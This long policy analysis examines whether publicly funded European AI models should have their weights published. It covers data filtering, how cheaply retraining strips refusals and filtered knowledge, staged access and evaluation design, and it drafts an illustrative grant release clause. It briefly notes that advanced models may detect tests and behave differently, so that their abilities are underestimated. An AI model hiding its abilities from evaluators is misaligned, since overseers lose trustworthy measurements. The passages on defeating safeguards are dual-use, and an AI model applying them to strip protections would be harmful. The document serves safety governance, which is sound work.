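Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, out of the training data for models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' knowledge of related subjects such as biology. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

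*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also deliberately worsened a model's medical performance at intervals during training.

Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which are specialised biological models like ESM3, with up to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, mainly those that infect humans, and left their other abilities largely intact. But further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every model size.

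| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Resistance to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biological threats | Up to 300 million tokens; under $100 of computing |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Ten times that of a leading method applied after training |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity and others | Similar to filtering, in a test with about 0.5 million tokens |
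| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 2.1 million tokens, against 0.1 million for filtering alone |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47–79 of computing |

The table shows real progress, but the safeguards still take very little effort to undo. Glarou and Jaggi made retraining 20 times harder than filtering alone did, yet it still took only 2.1 million tokens, about as much text as fifteen to twenty novels. The effort needed does seem to rise with model size, but EUROPA would be about 70 times larger than O'Brien's models, so any estimate for it is a long extrapolation.

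OpenAI's results with data filtering are less encouraging. It filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some biology data. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, which has about the same general capability and was trained without that halving. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish enough to check this.

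Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data than biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity papers from a small model's training data, but they measured how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could break into a network. Because coding and hacking draw on many of the same skills, filtering offers the least protection against hacking, which is currently the risk with the most evidence.

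Filtering is also harder for multilingual models such as Prelude and EUROPA. A list of suspicious English terms would miss the same information in Polish or Greek, and smaller languages offer fewer examples for training a filter.

### Safeguards that survive publication

| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans | Work only on services whose operators keep them |
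| Corrections and withdrawal | Reach only users who accept them |
| Refusal training | Stays in the weights, but users can remove it cheaply |
| Removing knowledge after training | Usually fails within a few hundred steps of retraining |
| Filtering the training data | Lasts much longer, until somebody retrains the model on suitable data |
| Suppressing knowledge during training | Lasted longer than filtering alone in small models |
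| Marks that identify a model or its output | Can help to trace copies, but users can disable or weaken many of them |
| Keeping part of the model private | Works while that part stays secret |

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in this field, several of which concern whether the safeguards in the middle of the table can ever be strong enough. Developers often report that a safeguard withstood hostile retraining on thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same methods, the best ones last only several hundred steps. Even if a safeguard lasts thousands of steps, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat it. Nobody yet knows whether the need for suitable data would stop many people.

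Keeping part of a model private is a compromise between hosting and open release. In one version, the user's computer runs some layers and the developer's server runs the rest. Casper and colleagues treat this as a possible step before full release. Splitting the model this way is slow because the two machines have to exchange data for every token. Attackers can also easily reconstruct the private part if it is small. European governments would give up much of the independence they want, since the developer can still switch off its server.

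Roland and colleagues' method seems more promising for a public funder. They trained one model with small removable modules, each of which held most of what the model had learned about one sensitive subject. A funder could ask a developer, for example, to publish the model without its virology module and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories. In their experiment with five combinations of modules, training the single model took about a fifth of the computing that five separately filtered models would have needed. But Roland and colleagues tested only a weak attacker, and they expect that one with much more data or computing could partly restore the removed knowledge.

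Gomes objects that retraining is a problem for closed models too. He cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through the retraining service that OpenAI offered to customers. This is a good reason to include any such service in the tests if Domyn hosts EUROPA. It is a weaker argument for publishing the weights, because a host can inspect the training data that customers upload or shut down the service after an incident.

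### Fully open projects

A base model like Prelude, published without refusal training or safety filtering, is in one respect easier to test because it has no refusals to hide what it can do. The lack of safeguards probably does little harm at Prelude's level of capability, because people can already download much more capable models with their refusals removed.

Even if OpenEuroLLM trains its next version of Prelude to refuse dangerous requests, anybody can still download the base model, which doesn't refuse them. This would matter more if the new version were highly capable. Refusal training can protect ordinary users from harmful answers, but a project that publishes its base model can't rely on that training to stop deliberate misuse.

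Publishing checkpoints creates a similar difficulty, because earlier ones will lack any safeguard added late in training. Glarou and Jaggi found that starting their suppression late in training gave the most resistance. But in a model with 521 million parameters, starting at the beginning kept about 85% of the benefit and did less damage to other abilities. Starting early would therefore be the better choice for a project that wants to publish every checkpoint.

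Publishing the training data can undermine filtering. If a project releases its original collection, its filter and the filtered result, other people can see exactly what was removed and train the model on it. The removed documents might then be a ready-made version of the dataset that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would be expensive to assemble. They published their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

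A European project could do the same without giving up much openness. It could publish the data it used for training, describe the filter in general terms and keep the removed documents private. This would probably satisfy the Digital Europe call, which requires the "training datasets", because the model never learned from the removed documents. It is less clear whether the project could withhold the exact filter, because the call also requires algorithms.

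Keeping the removed material secret would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the filter had removed harmless medical material along with dangerous biology, or had treated some languages worse than others. The project could instead let a few independent researchers inspect the material. Secrecy would also achieve little where the source is already public, as with the web collections behind much of Prelude's data, because a determined person could search the same collections.

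### False reassurance

A model can pass a careful test and later prove dangerous because people find better ways to use it. Casper and colleagues note that a small amount of extra training, or more time to reason, can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. Kimi K3, for example, quickly became much better at hacking after further training. Few attackers could afford that much training, but a large company or a government could.

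A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Tse and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Testers might then underestimate what the model can do, even with full access to the weights.

Chance matters too. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated attack. Its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time:

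(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05

Attackers can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the modified gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. That many failures would probably expose an intruder on a live network, but they matter much less to someone searching for software flaws on a private machine.

Comparisons with other models should stay valid for longer than absolute scores. If the testers modify both EUROPA and Kimi and find EUROPA clearly worse at hacking, a better tool released next year will probably improve both, and criminals will still prefer Kimi. A finding that EUROPA can't break into a company network could be out of date within months. The comparison is less reliable if EUROPA has an unusual strength that a new tool could build on, such as a specialised scientific skill.

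An evaluation can justify an irreversible release when the model is much less capable than the models people can already download. It gives much weaker support for releasing a model that is more capable than those and barely passes, since a small improvement after release could push it over the limit.

### False alarms

A strict test can also block harmless models. The modified gpt-oss beat the experts on the questions about biological attacks, so a rule against publishing any model that does so would have stopped its release. Yet its score was statistically indistinguishable from those of three open models already available to download. According to METR, o3 also beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI still judged it below High.

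A model can score well on some tests without having the knowledge they are meant to measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biological threats, where random guessing would score 25%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. A funder that used the original set might have concluded that a model had dangerous knowledge when it was only good at guessing.

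If failing any one test blocks a release, adding tests can block a larger share of harmless models. Ten independent tests that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models would together block about 40% of them.

Whether a stricter test is worthwhile depends on how likely danger is. Suppose, as in the earlier example with invented numbers, that publishing a harmless model is worth 100 units, publishing a dangerous one does 500 units of harm, and hosting either is worth 30. A funder could replace a test that catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones with a stricter test that catches 80% but wrongly flags 20%. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous and both tests cost the same, the change in expected value is:

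0.2 × 530 × p − 0.1 × 70 × (1 − p) = 113p − 7

The first part is the gain from hosting more of the dangerous models instead of publishing them, and the second is the loss from hosting more of the harmless ones. The stricter test is better only if p is above about 6%. For a model that trails several existing open ones, the chance of adding serious danger is probably lower than that, so the stricter test would mostly delay useful releases. For a model that leads in hacking or biology, the stricter test could easily be better.

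A funder can reduce both kinds of error by having the same testers modify and test the best existing open models alongside the new one. This would show whether a high score is unusual or whether a skilled team can now get it from any good model. But it multiplies the work, and Wallace and colleagues said they lacked the capacity to do it for every model in their comparison.

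## How a funder could write and enforce a release condition

A test is little use unless the funder and the developer agree beforehand who will run it and what will happen depending on the result. Funders have little experience writing such terms for AI models, but they have attached conditions to other risky research for years. Some of those conditions would be worth copying, though others were reasonable ideas that went badly wrong.

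### Approval powers in EU grants

Horizon Europe already restricts research according to how objectionable it is. In its grant template, the European Commission (2026) refuses to fund some work, such as human reproductive cloning. It allows research on human embryonic stem cells only if the work plan describes it or the funder approves it in writing. A team whose work raises other ethical issues must get the necessary approvals before starting the task and follow any extra requirements from an ethics panel, which can add them during the project after a check or an audit.

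The template also contains a veto procedure that a funder could use in a release condition. If the call provides for it, a team must notify the funder before it transfers results, or licenses them exclusively, to an organisation outside the EU and associated countries. The team must include an assessment of the likely effect on EU interests, including security. The funder has 60 days to object or attach conditions, and the team must wait. If the funder doesn't respond, the team can apparently go ahead.

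This veto wouldn't stop anybody from publishing weights under an open licence, because it doesn't cover non-exclusive licences. The equivalent clause for Euratom, the EU's nuclear research programme, is broader and does cover them. Neither clause provides much evidence about how well officials would judge dangerous research. American funders have tried to judge such research since 2012, with mixed results.

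### American rules on dangerous pathogens

If a funder discovered a dangerous ability in a finished model and the contract didn't cover it, the funder would be in much the same position as a US advisory board that examined two unpublished papers on a bird flu virus in late 2011. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, and the researchers had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. The board had no legal power over the papers, and the government had no general policy for such work. The board recommended leaving out some details, then reversed itself in March 2012 and supported full publication.

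Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces the rules that followed. From 2013, they consisted of a trigger for extra review, a set of principles the research had to satisfy, and a review above the level of the agency proposing to fund it. The early triggers named particular viruses. By 2017, the trigger depended on how transmissible and how deadly the resulting pathogen was likely to be, regardless of what the researchers had started with.

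Few projects met that trigger. The US health department reviewed four proposals in about seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another and rejected the last. Yet in 63 of 361 responses to a survey that Epstein cites, biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work never reached the reviewers.

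In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that covered pathogens likely to cause moderate as well as severe disease and removed earlier exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance. Universities had a year to prepare. Gillum (2025), in *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, describes institutions that searched their research inventories, rewrote protocols and in some cases converted laboratories to a higher level of containment. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, an executive order cancelled it. The order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. It called for a new policy within 120 days, but that policy took more than 14 months.

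Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had to decide which grants the order covered. Its staff listed projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not. According to an NIH statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the deputy director told them to submit the full list instead. The Treatment Action Group, a health campaign organisation, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among more than 40 suspended awards, and NIH had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. ASM, the American microbiologists' society, protested that the suspended work was already closely scrutinised.

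The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bars agencies from funding work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent resistant to treatment, if serious harm to society could follow. Researchers first assess their own proposals, and work that might produce one of these outcomes goes to a single independent review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared free of such risks each year. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

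Critics of the new policy include people who wanted stricter rules. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that some of them feared the vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government would support. ASM argued that stopping such broad categories of research would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed as paused the research that NIH had flagged, pending instructions from NIH. Some projects had probably been on hold for more than a year by then.

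The trigger seems to have mattered most in these policies. A narrow one led to four reviews in seven years, while a vague one stopped more than 40 projects within a few months. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (2026) adds that researchers and NIH reportedly had difficulty applying the 2025 criteria uniformly. The burden on laboratories is easy to document, but it is unknown, and probably impossible to know, whether any of the policies prevented an accident.

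NIH once wrote a much more precise trigger into a grant that paid for coronavirus research in Wuhan. If an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original, the laboratory had to stop and report it. Anyone with the measurements could tell whether the condition applied. But enforcement still depended on the laboratory reporting honestly and on time, which is a good reason to have an outsider do the measuring.

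An AI funder can wait and test the actual model, provided the developer protects the weights, because a model that nobody outside the project can obtain does much less harm. This is a big advantage over NIH, whose reviewers have to predict an experiment's result beforehand because creating a dangerous virus is itself dangerous.

One of the older pathogen principles also resembles marginal risk. Under the 2017 rules, federally funded researchers could create an enhanced pathogen only if it was a credible source of a future pandemic even without their work. Epstein calls this the most important principle and criticises the May 2024 policy for leaving it out, because research on a threat that would otherwise never exist adds risk with little benefit. For AI models, the equivalent would be to release a model with a dangerous ability only if people can already get that ability elsewhere.

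However, the American rules would be of little direct use for models. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the July policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A grant for a protein-design model like ESM3 would normally not be reviewed unless someone proposed to make a dangerous organism with it.

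### The record of staged access

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at a staged release. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, several university groups studied GPT-2, including how convincing people found its writing. With the final release, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

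The delay produced useful research, but it didn't keep the technology scarce for long. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model and estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing. The delay may have contributed to the absence of misuse, but GPT-2 was probably just too weak to do much harm. OpenAI hadn't set a public test that the model had to pass, so outsiders couldn't tell what would have stopped the release.

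In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, under a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later somebody posted the files on the internet forum 4chan, and copies soon spread beyond Meta's control. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked a copy of one of Mistral's models. A funder should therefore assume that weights sent to many institutions will become public. After a leak, the licence would still restrict hospitals and companies that respect it but would not stop criminals from using the model.

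Most trusted-access schemes since then have kept the weights on the developer's machines. In May 2025 Anthropic added filters against biological misuse to its strongest model and allowed exemptions for vetted customers with legitimate scientific work. OpenAI started a programme in February 2026 that gives identified security professionals wider access to its models' hacking abilities. Later that year, selected organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws. Also that year, Z.ai let security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. These schemes show that an early-access stage can help defenders. They are too recent to show how often vetted users abuse their access, and they tend to favour large, well-known organisations that are easy to vet.

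| Stage | Research | Business use | Independence | Leaks and costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers work on the developer's machines | Safety evaluation by a few outsiders | Almost none | Europe holds the file, but users gain nothing | Lowest risk of a leak; staff and secure machines |
| Hosted service for vetted users | Experiments on the model's answers | Pilot projects and defensive security work | Users depend on the host and its government | Vetting; small organisations may miss out |
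| Hosted service for everyone | The same, for many more people | Most ordinary products, but not the most confidential data | Users still depend on the host | Permanent running costs; some misuse gets past the filters |
| Weights for vetted institutions | Nearly everything, including the model's internal calculations | Adaptation to confidential data, if the licence allows it | Strong for the chosen institutions | One careless or disloyal user can make the weights public |
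| Open weights after a delay | Everything | Everything, with an older model | Full | Irreversible; months of lost use |

The open hosted service is probably the most useful stage for a publicly funded model, because it keeps most of the ordinary benefits without giving out the file. It doesn't have to be very expensive at first. One copy of a 500-billion-parameter model would need about 16 data-centre processors. Running them for a year would take roughly 140,000 processor-hours and cost about €350,000, assuming a price of €2.50 an hour. A service for all of Europe would need many copies, plus staff to run it and watch for abuse.

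Hosting preserves less of what governments mean by sovereignty than the other options do, but storing copies of the weights in two or more countries would let another operator restart the service.

### An illustrative clause

The terms below are an illustration for a project like EUROPA. No funder has proposed them, and the numbers are invented.

| Element | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| Who gets screened | Any language model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and any model trained on biological sequences |
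| Trigger for a full evaluation | With its refusals removed, the model is not clearly worse than the best downloadable model at hacking or in biology |
| Evaluation plan | The funder, developer and evaluator agree the tests, the imagined attacker's budget and the margins before the main training run |
| Evaluator | An outside body with no stake in the project, working on secured machines with full access to the weights |
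| Decision rule | Publish if any advantage over the best downloadable model is clearly below 10 percentage points; withhold the weights if it is clearly above; otherwise test again |
| Still unclear after a second round | For hacking, publish after 90 days of hosted access for defenders; for biology, withhold until the next review |
| Deadline | 14 days for screening and 90 days for the full evaluation, including any second round |
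| No decision in time | A reserve evaluator gets 45 days; if it also fails to report, the developer may publish |
| Appeal | Three experts named in the contract decide within 30 days, and the weights stay private until then |
| Funding | The funder pays for the tests and reserves 2% of the computing award for them |
| If the weights stay private | A hosted service at cost price, stored copies in two countries, a review every six months, and publication once a downloadable model comes within 10 points |
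| Published in every case | A technical report, the test results without dangerous details, a catalogue of the training data, and a smaller model that has passed screening |

Training compute only determines which language models get a short screening. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover Apertus but not Prelude. It would also cover EUROPA if Domyn trained it on at least 13 trillion tokens, even if the model used only 13 billion parameters at a time. OpenEuroLLM's 32-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold after about 5.2 trillion tokens. The second route into screening exists because a small biological model could be dangerous at a tiny fraction of this compute.

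The comparison uses the models available for download on the day of the test, because a baseline fixed at signing could block a release over abilities that public models already have.

The full evaluation has a 90-day limit, like the American review body's, but the clause makes the limit binding. Even so, if downloadable models trail closed ones by only four to seven months, EUROPA could lose much of its advantage during a three-month delay. The clause therefore reserves the full evaluation for models that might add something beyond what is already available.

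The riskiest term in the table lets the developer publish when nobody reports in time. A funder could reverse it, but then officials could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. American experience suggests this danger is real. A 2014 funding pause on some pathogen research lasted until December 2017 at the health department, and other departments never set up the review process that would have ended it for them. A reserve evaluator is a compromise that makes an untested release unlikely without letting anyone block a model through inaction.

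The tests would be affordable. If the evaluator had EUROPA and three comparison models each make 800 long hacking attempts, the computing would cost about $272,000 at the highest price per attempt that the UK AI Security Institute has reported. Skilled staff might well cost more than the computing. Reserving 2% of EUROPA's likely share of the supercomputer JUPITER would provide about 106,000 processor-hours for retraining the model as an attacker might.

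### Three possible results

Suppose that EUROPA is no better than existing open models. In the screening, each model gets 50 attempts at a set of hacking tasks. EUROPA succeeds in 10 (20%) and Kimi in 22 (44%). Allowing for chance, EUROPA is about 9 to 39 percentage points worse. If it also does clearly worse in biology, Domyn can publish the weights after two weeks. The funder has paid for a small test and can show the public why the release was reasonable.

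Suppose that EUROPA is unusually good at biology. In the full evaluation, with 200 attempts per model, EUROPA succeeds in 61% and the best downloadable model in 38%. The advantage is 23 points, give or take about 8. Even the low end of that range is above 10 points, so the weights stay private. Domyn could offer the hosted service with biological filters, give vetted laboratories supervised access, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge and resubmit the model.

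This result could suit Domyn, since a company that must not publish its model has no competitors selling the same one. The clause therefore limits the hosted service to cost price and requires a smaller open model, because a developer might otherwise have a financial reason to fail the test. The stored copies and the six-monthly review also make it harder for a temporary restriction to become a private monopoly.

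The hardest case is an unclear result. Suppose EUROPA succeeds in 42% of the hacking attempts and the best downloadable model in 34%. With 200 attempts each, the margin of error at the 90% level is:

1.645 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 200 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 200) ≈ 0.08

EUROPA's true advantage could therefore be from 0 to about 16 points. A second round that brings the total to 800 attempts each would halve the margin of error to about 4 points. If the measured advantage fell to 5 points, the range would be 1 to 9 and Domyn could publish. If it stayed at 8, the range would be 4 to 12, still unclear.

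At that point more tests would probably waste time, and somebody has to accept a risk. The clause treats hacking and new diseases differently because defenders can use 90 days of hosted access to look for software flaws, and another open model may soon be just as good at hacking. The same 90 days would do much less to prepare hospitals for a new disease. A funder could reasonably choose other defaults, but it should choose them before it knows whose model is affected.

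Chance alone would rarely produce the wrong decision under this rule. A model exactly as good as its best rival would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being withheld after the first round of a single test. A model with a real advantage of 20 points would be withheld about two times in three after the first round, and almost always after the second. These figures assume that every attempt is independent, but repeated attempts at the same task aren't, so a proper analysis would give wider ranges. They also don't measure whether the tasks resemble a real attack.

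### Enforcing the clause

A funder has to enforce a release condition before publication, because a penalty can't bring the weights back. The simplest method is to pay the developer in stages. SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, already does this for AI companies in its *Next Frontier AI* competition. Up to ten teams get as much as €3 million each, up to six continue with as much as €8 million, and up to three reach a final stage worth as much as €15.5 million. After each stage, a jury reviews the teams' results for breakthrough potential. The published terms don't include a safety test, but the same structure could support one.

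For EUROPA, the funder could hold back part of the computing time until the parties agree on the evaluation plan, and another part until the evaluator receives the weights. This wouldn't stop a developer determined to publish early. Exclusion from future EU funding, which the Horizon Europe template already mentions as a possible sanction, would be a stronger deterrent for a university or a company that depends on public computers. The US government goes further by making compliance with the pathogen policy material to payment, so an institution that makes a false declaration could face a fraud claim.

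The position of the release condition in the contract also matters. In the Horizon Europe template, the special rules in Annex 5 override the general terms, which override the work plan. If a funder put the condition only in the work plan and an unconditional publication duty in Annex 5, the duty would override the condition.

The developer also has to keep the weights safe during the evaluation. The funder could require the evaluator to work on the machine where the developer trained the model, so that nobody needs to send the weights anywhere. That would limit the number of people with access, which seems worth some inconvenience given the LLaMA leak.

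### The Commission as funder, promoter and regulator

The Commission pays for European models, advertises them as proof of European independence and enforces the AI Act against their developers. Its digital department, DG CONNECT, has a role in both funding and enforcement. It managed the call that led to OpenEuroLLM, and it includes the AI Office.

Officials who have praised EUROPA for a year might not welcome a finding that the weights can't be released to the public, so they would have a reason to prefer easy tests or a generous reading of an unclear result. The Commission might also hold back a harmless European model after an embarrassing incident elsewhere, to show that it was strict. In either case, a competing company could fairly ask whether the AI Office treats EUROPA the same way it treats others.

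The funder also bears little of the cost of a mistake. The Horizon Europe template excludes the funder's liability for damage to third parties, even for gross negligence. Third parties might still be able to sue because they never signed the contract, but the clause shows how the drafters divided the risk.

American officials moved pathogen reviews above the funding agency to reduce this kind of conflict. Epstein says the arrangement provides "some measure of independence", which seems about right, since NIH is part of the health department that reviewed its proposals. The 2026 policy also requires the review body to name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year. But the funding agency still makes the final decision, and the events at NIH in 2025 show that a senior official can override the specialists if the rule is vague enough.

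Moving the decision to another Commission department would therefore help only a little. A better approach would leave the Commission nothing to decide after the test. In the illustrative clause, the evaluator measures the model, and the rule agreed before training determines what happens. The Commission would choose the rule and pay the bill, but it couldn't change the outcome if it disliked the result.

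Somebody still has to choose the evaluator. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts that can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The panel could propose evaluators and hear appeals, though the Commission appoints its members. National institutes could do some of the testing, and a funder could add experts from outside the EU. Few organisations have the necessary skills, and many of those already work for the large AI companies, so avoiding every conflict of interest is unrealistic, but publishing them is a reasonable minimum.

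None of this would limit the AI Office's powers. The Commission could still act against Domyn if the AI Office found that the company had neglected its legal duties, even if EUROPA had passed the funder's test. Sharing the evaluation would save work, but the AI Office should reach its own conclusion, and staff who had helped to select or promote the project should not work on the case.

### Grants already signed

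Adding a condition to an existing grant is harder, because the Commission and the grant recipient must both sign any amendment. The Horizon Europe template also requires amendments to be fair to losing applicants, so a short test would probably be easier to add than a permanent right to keep the model closed.

To give a developer a reason to agree, the funder could offer to pay for the tests, extend the deadline or provide more computing time. Many developers might also welcome an agreed exemption from the publication duty if their model proved dangerous. Ending the grant wouldn't free them from that duty, because under the template the dissemination duties continue after termination.

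The ethics rules may offer a shortcut, because an ethics panel can add binding requirements after a review. The Commission could ask a panel to require a misuse evaluation in a Horizon Europe project already under way. That might be defensible for a model that designs proteins. Using it to block the publication of a general language model would stretch a procedure that the drafters seem to have meant mainly for the conduct of research, and the team could challenge the decision in court.

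Adding a release condition to a new award is easier than changing an existing contract. OpenEuroLLM still needs more computing time, and EUROPA may need more than its first year's allocation. EuroHPC could attach a release condition to any additional time without reopening the original contract. The condition would cover only models trained with that time, but those would probably be the most capable.
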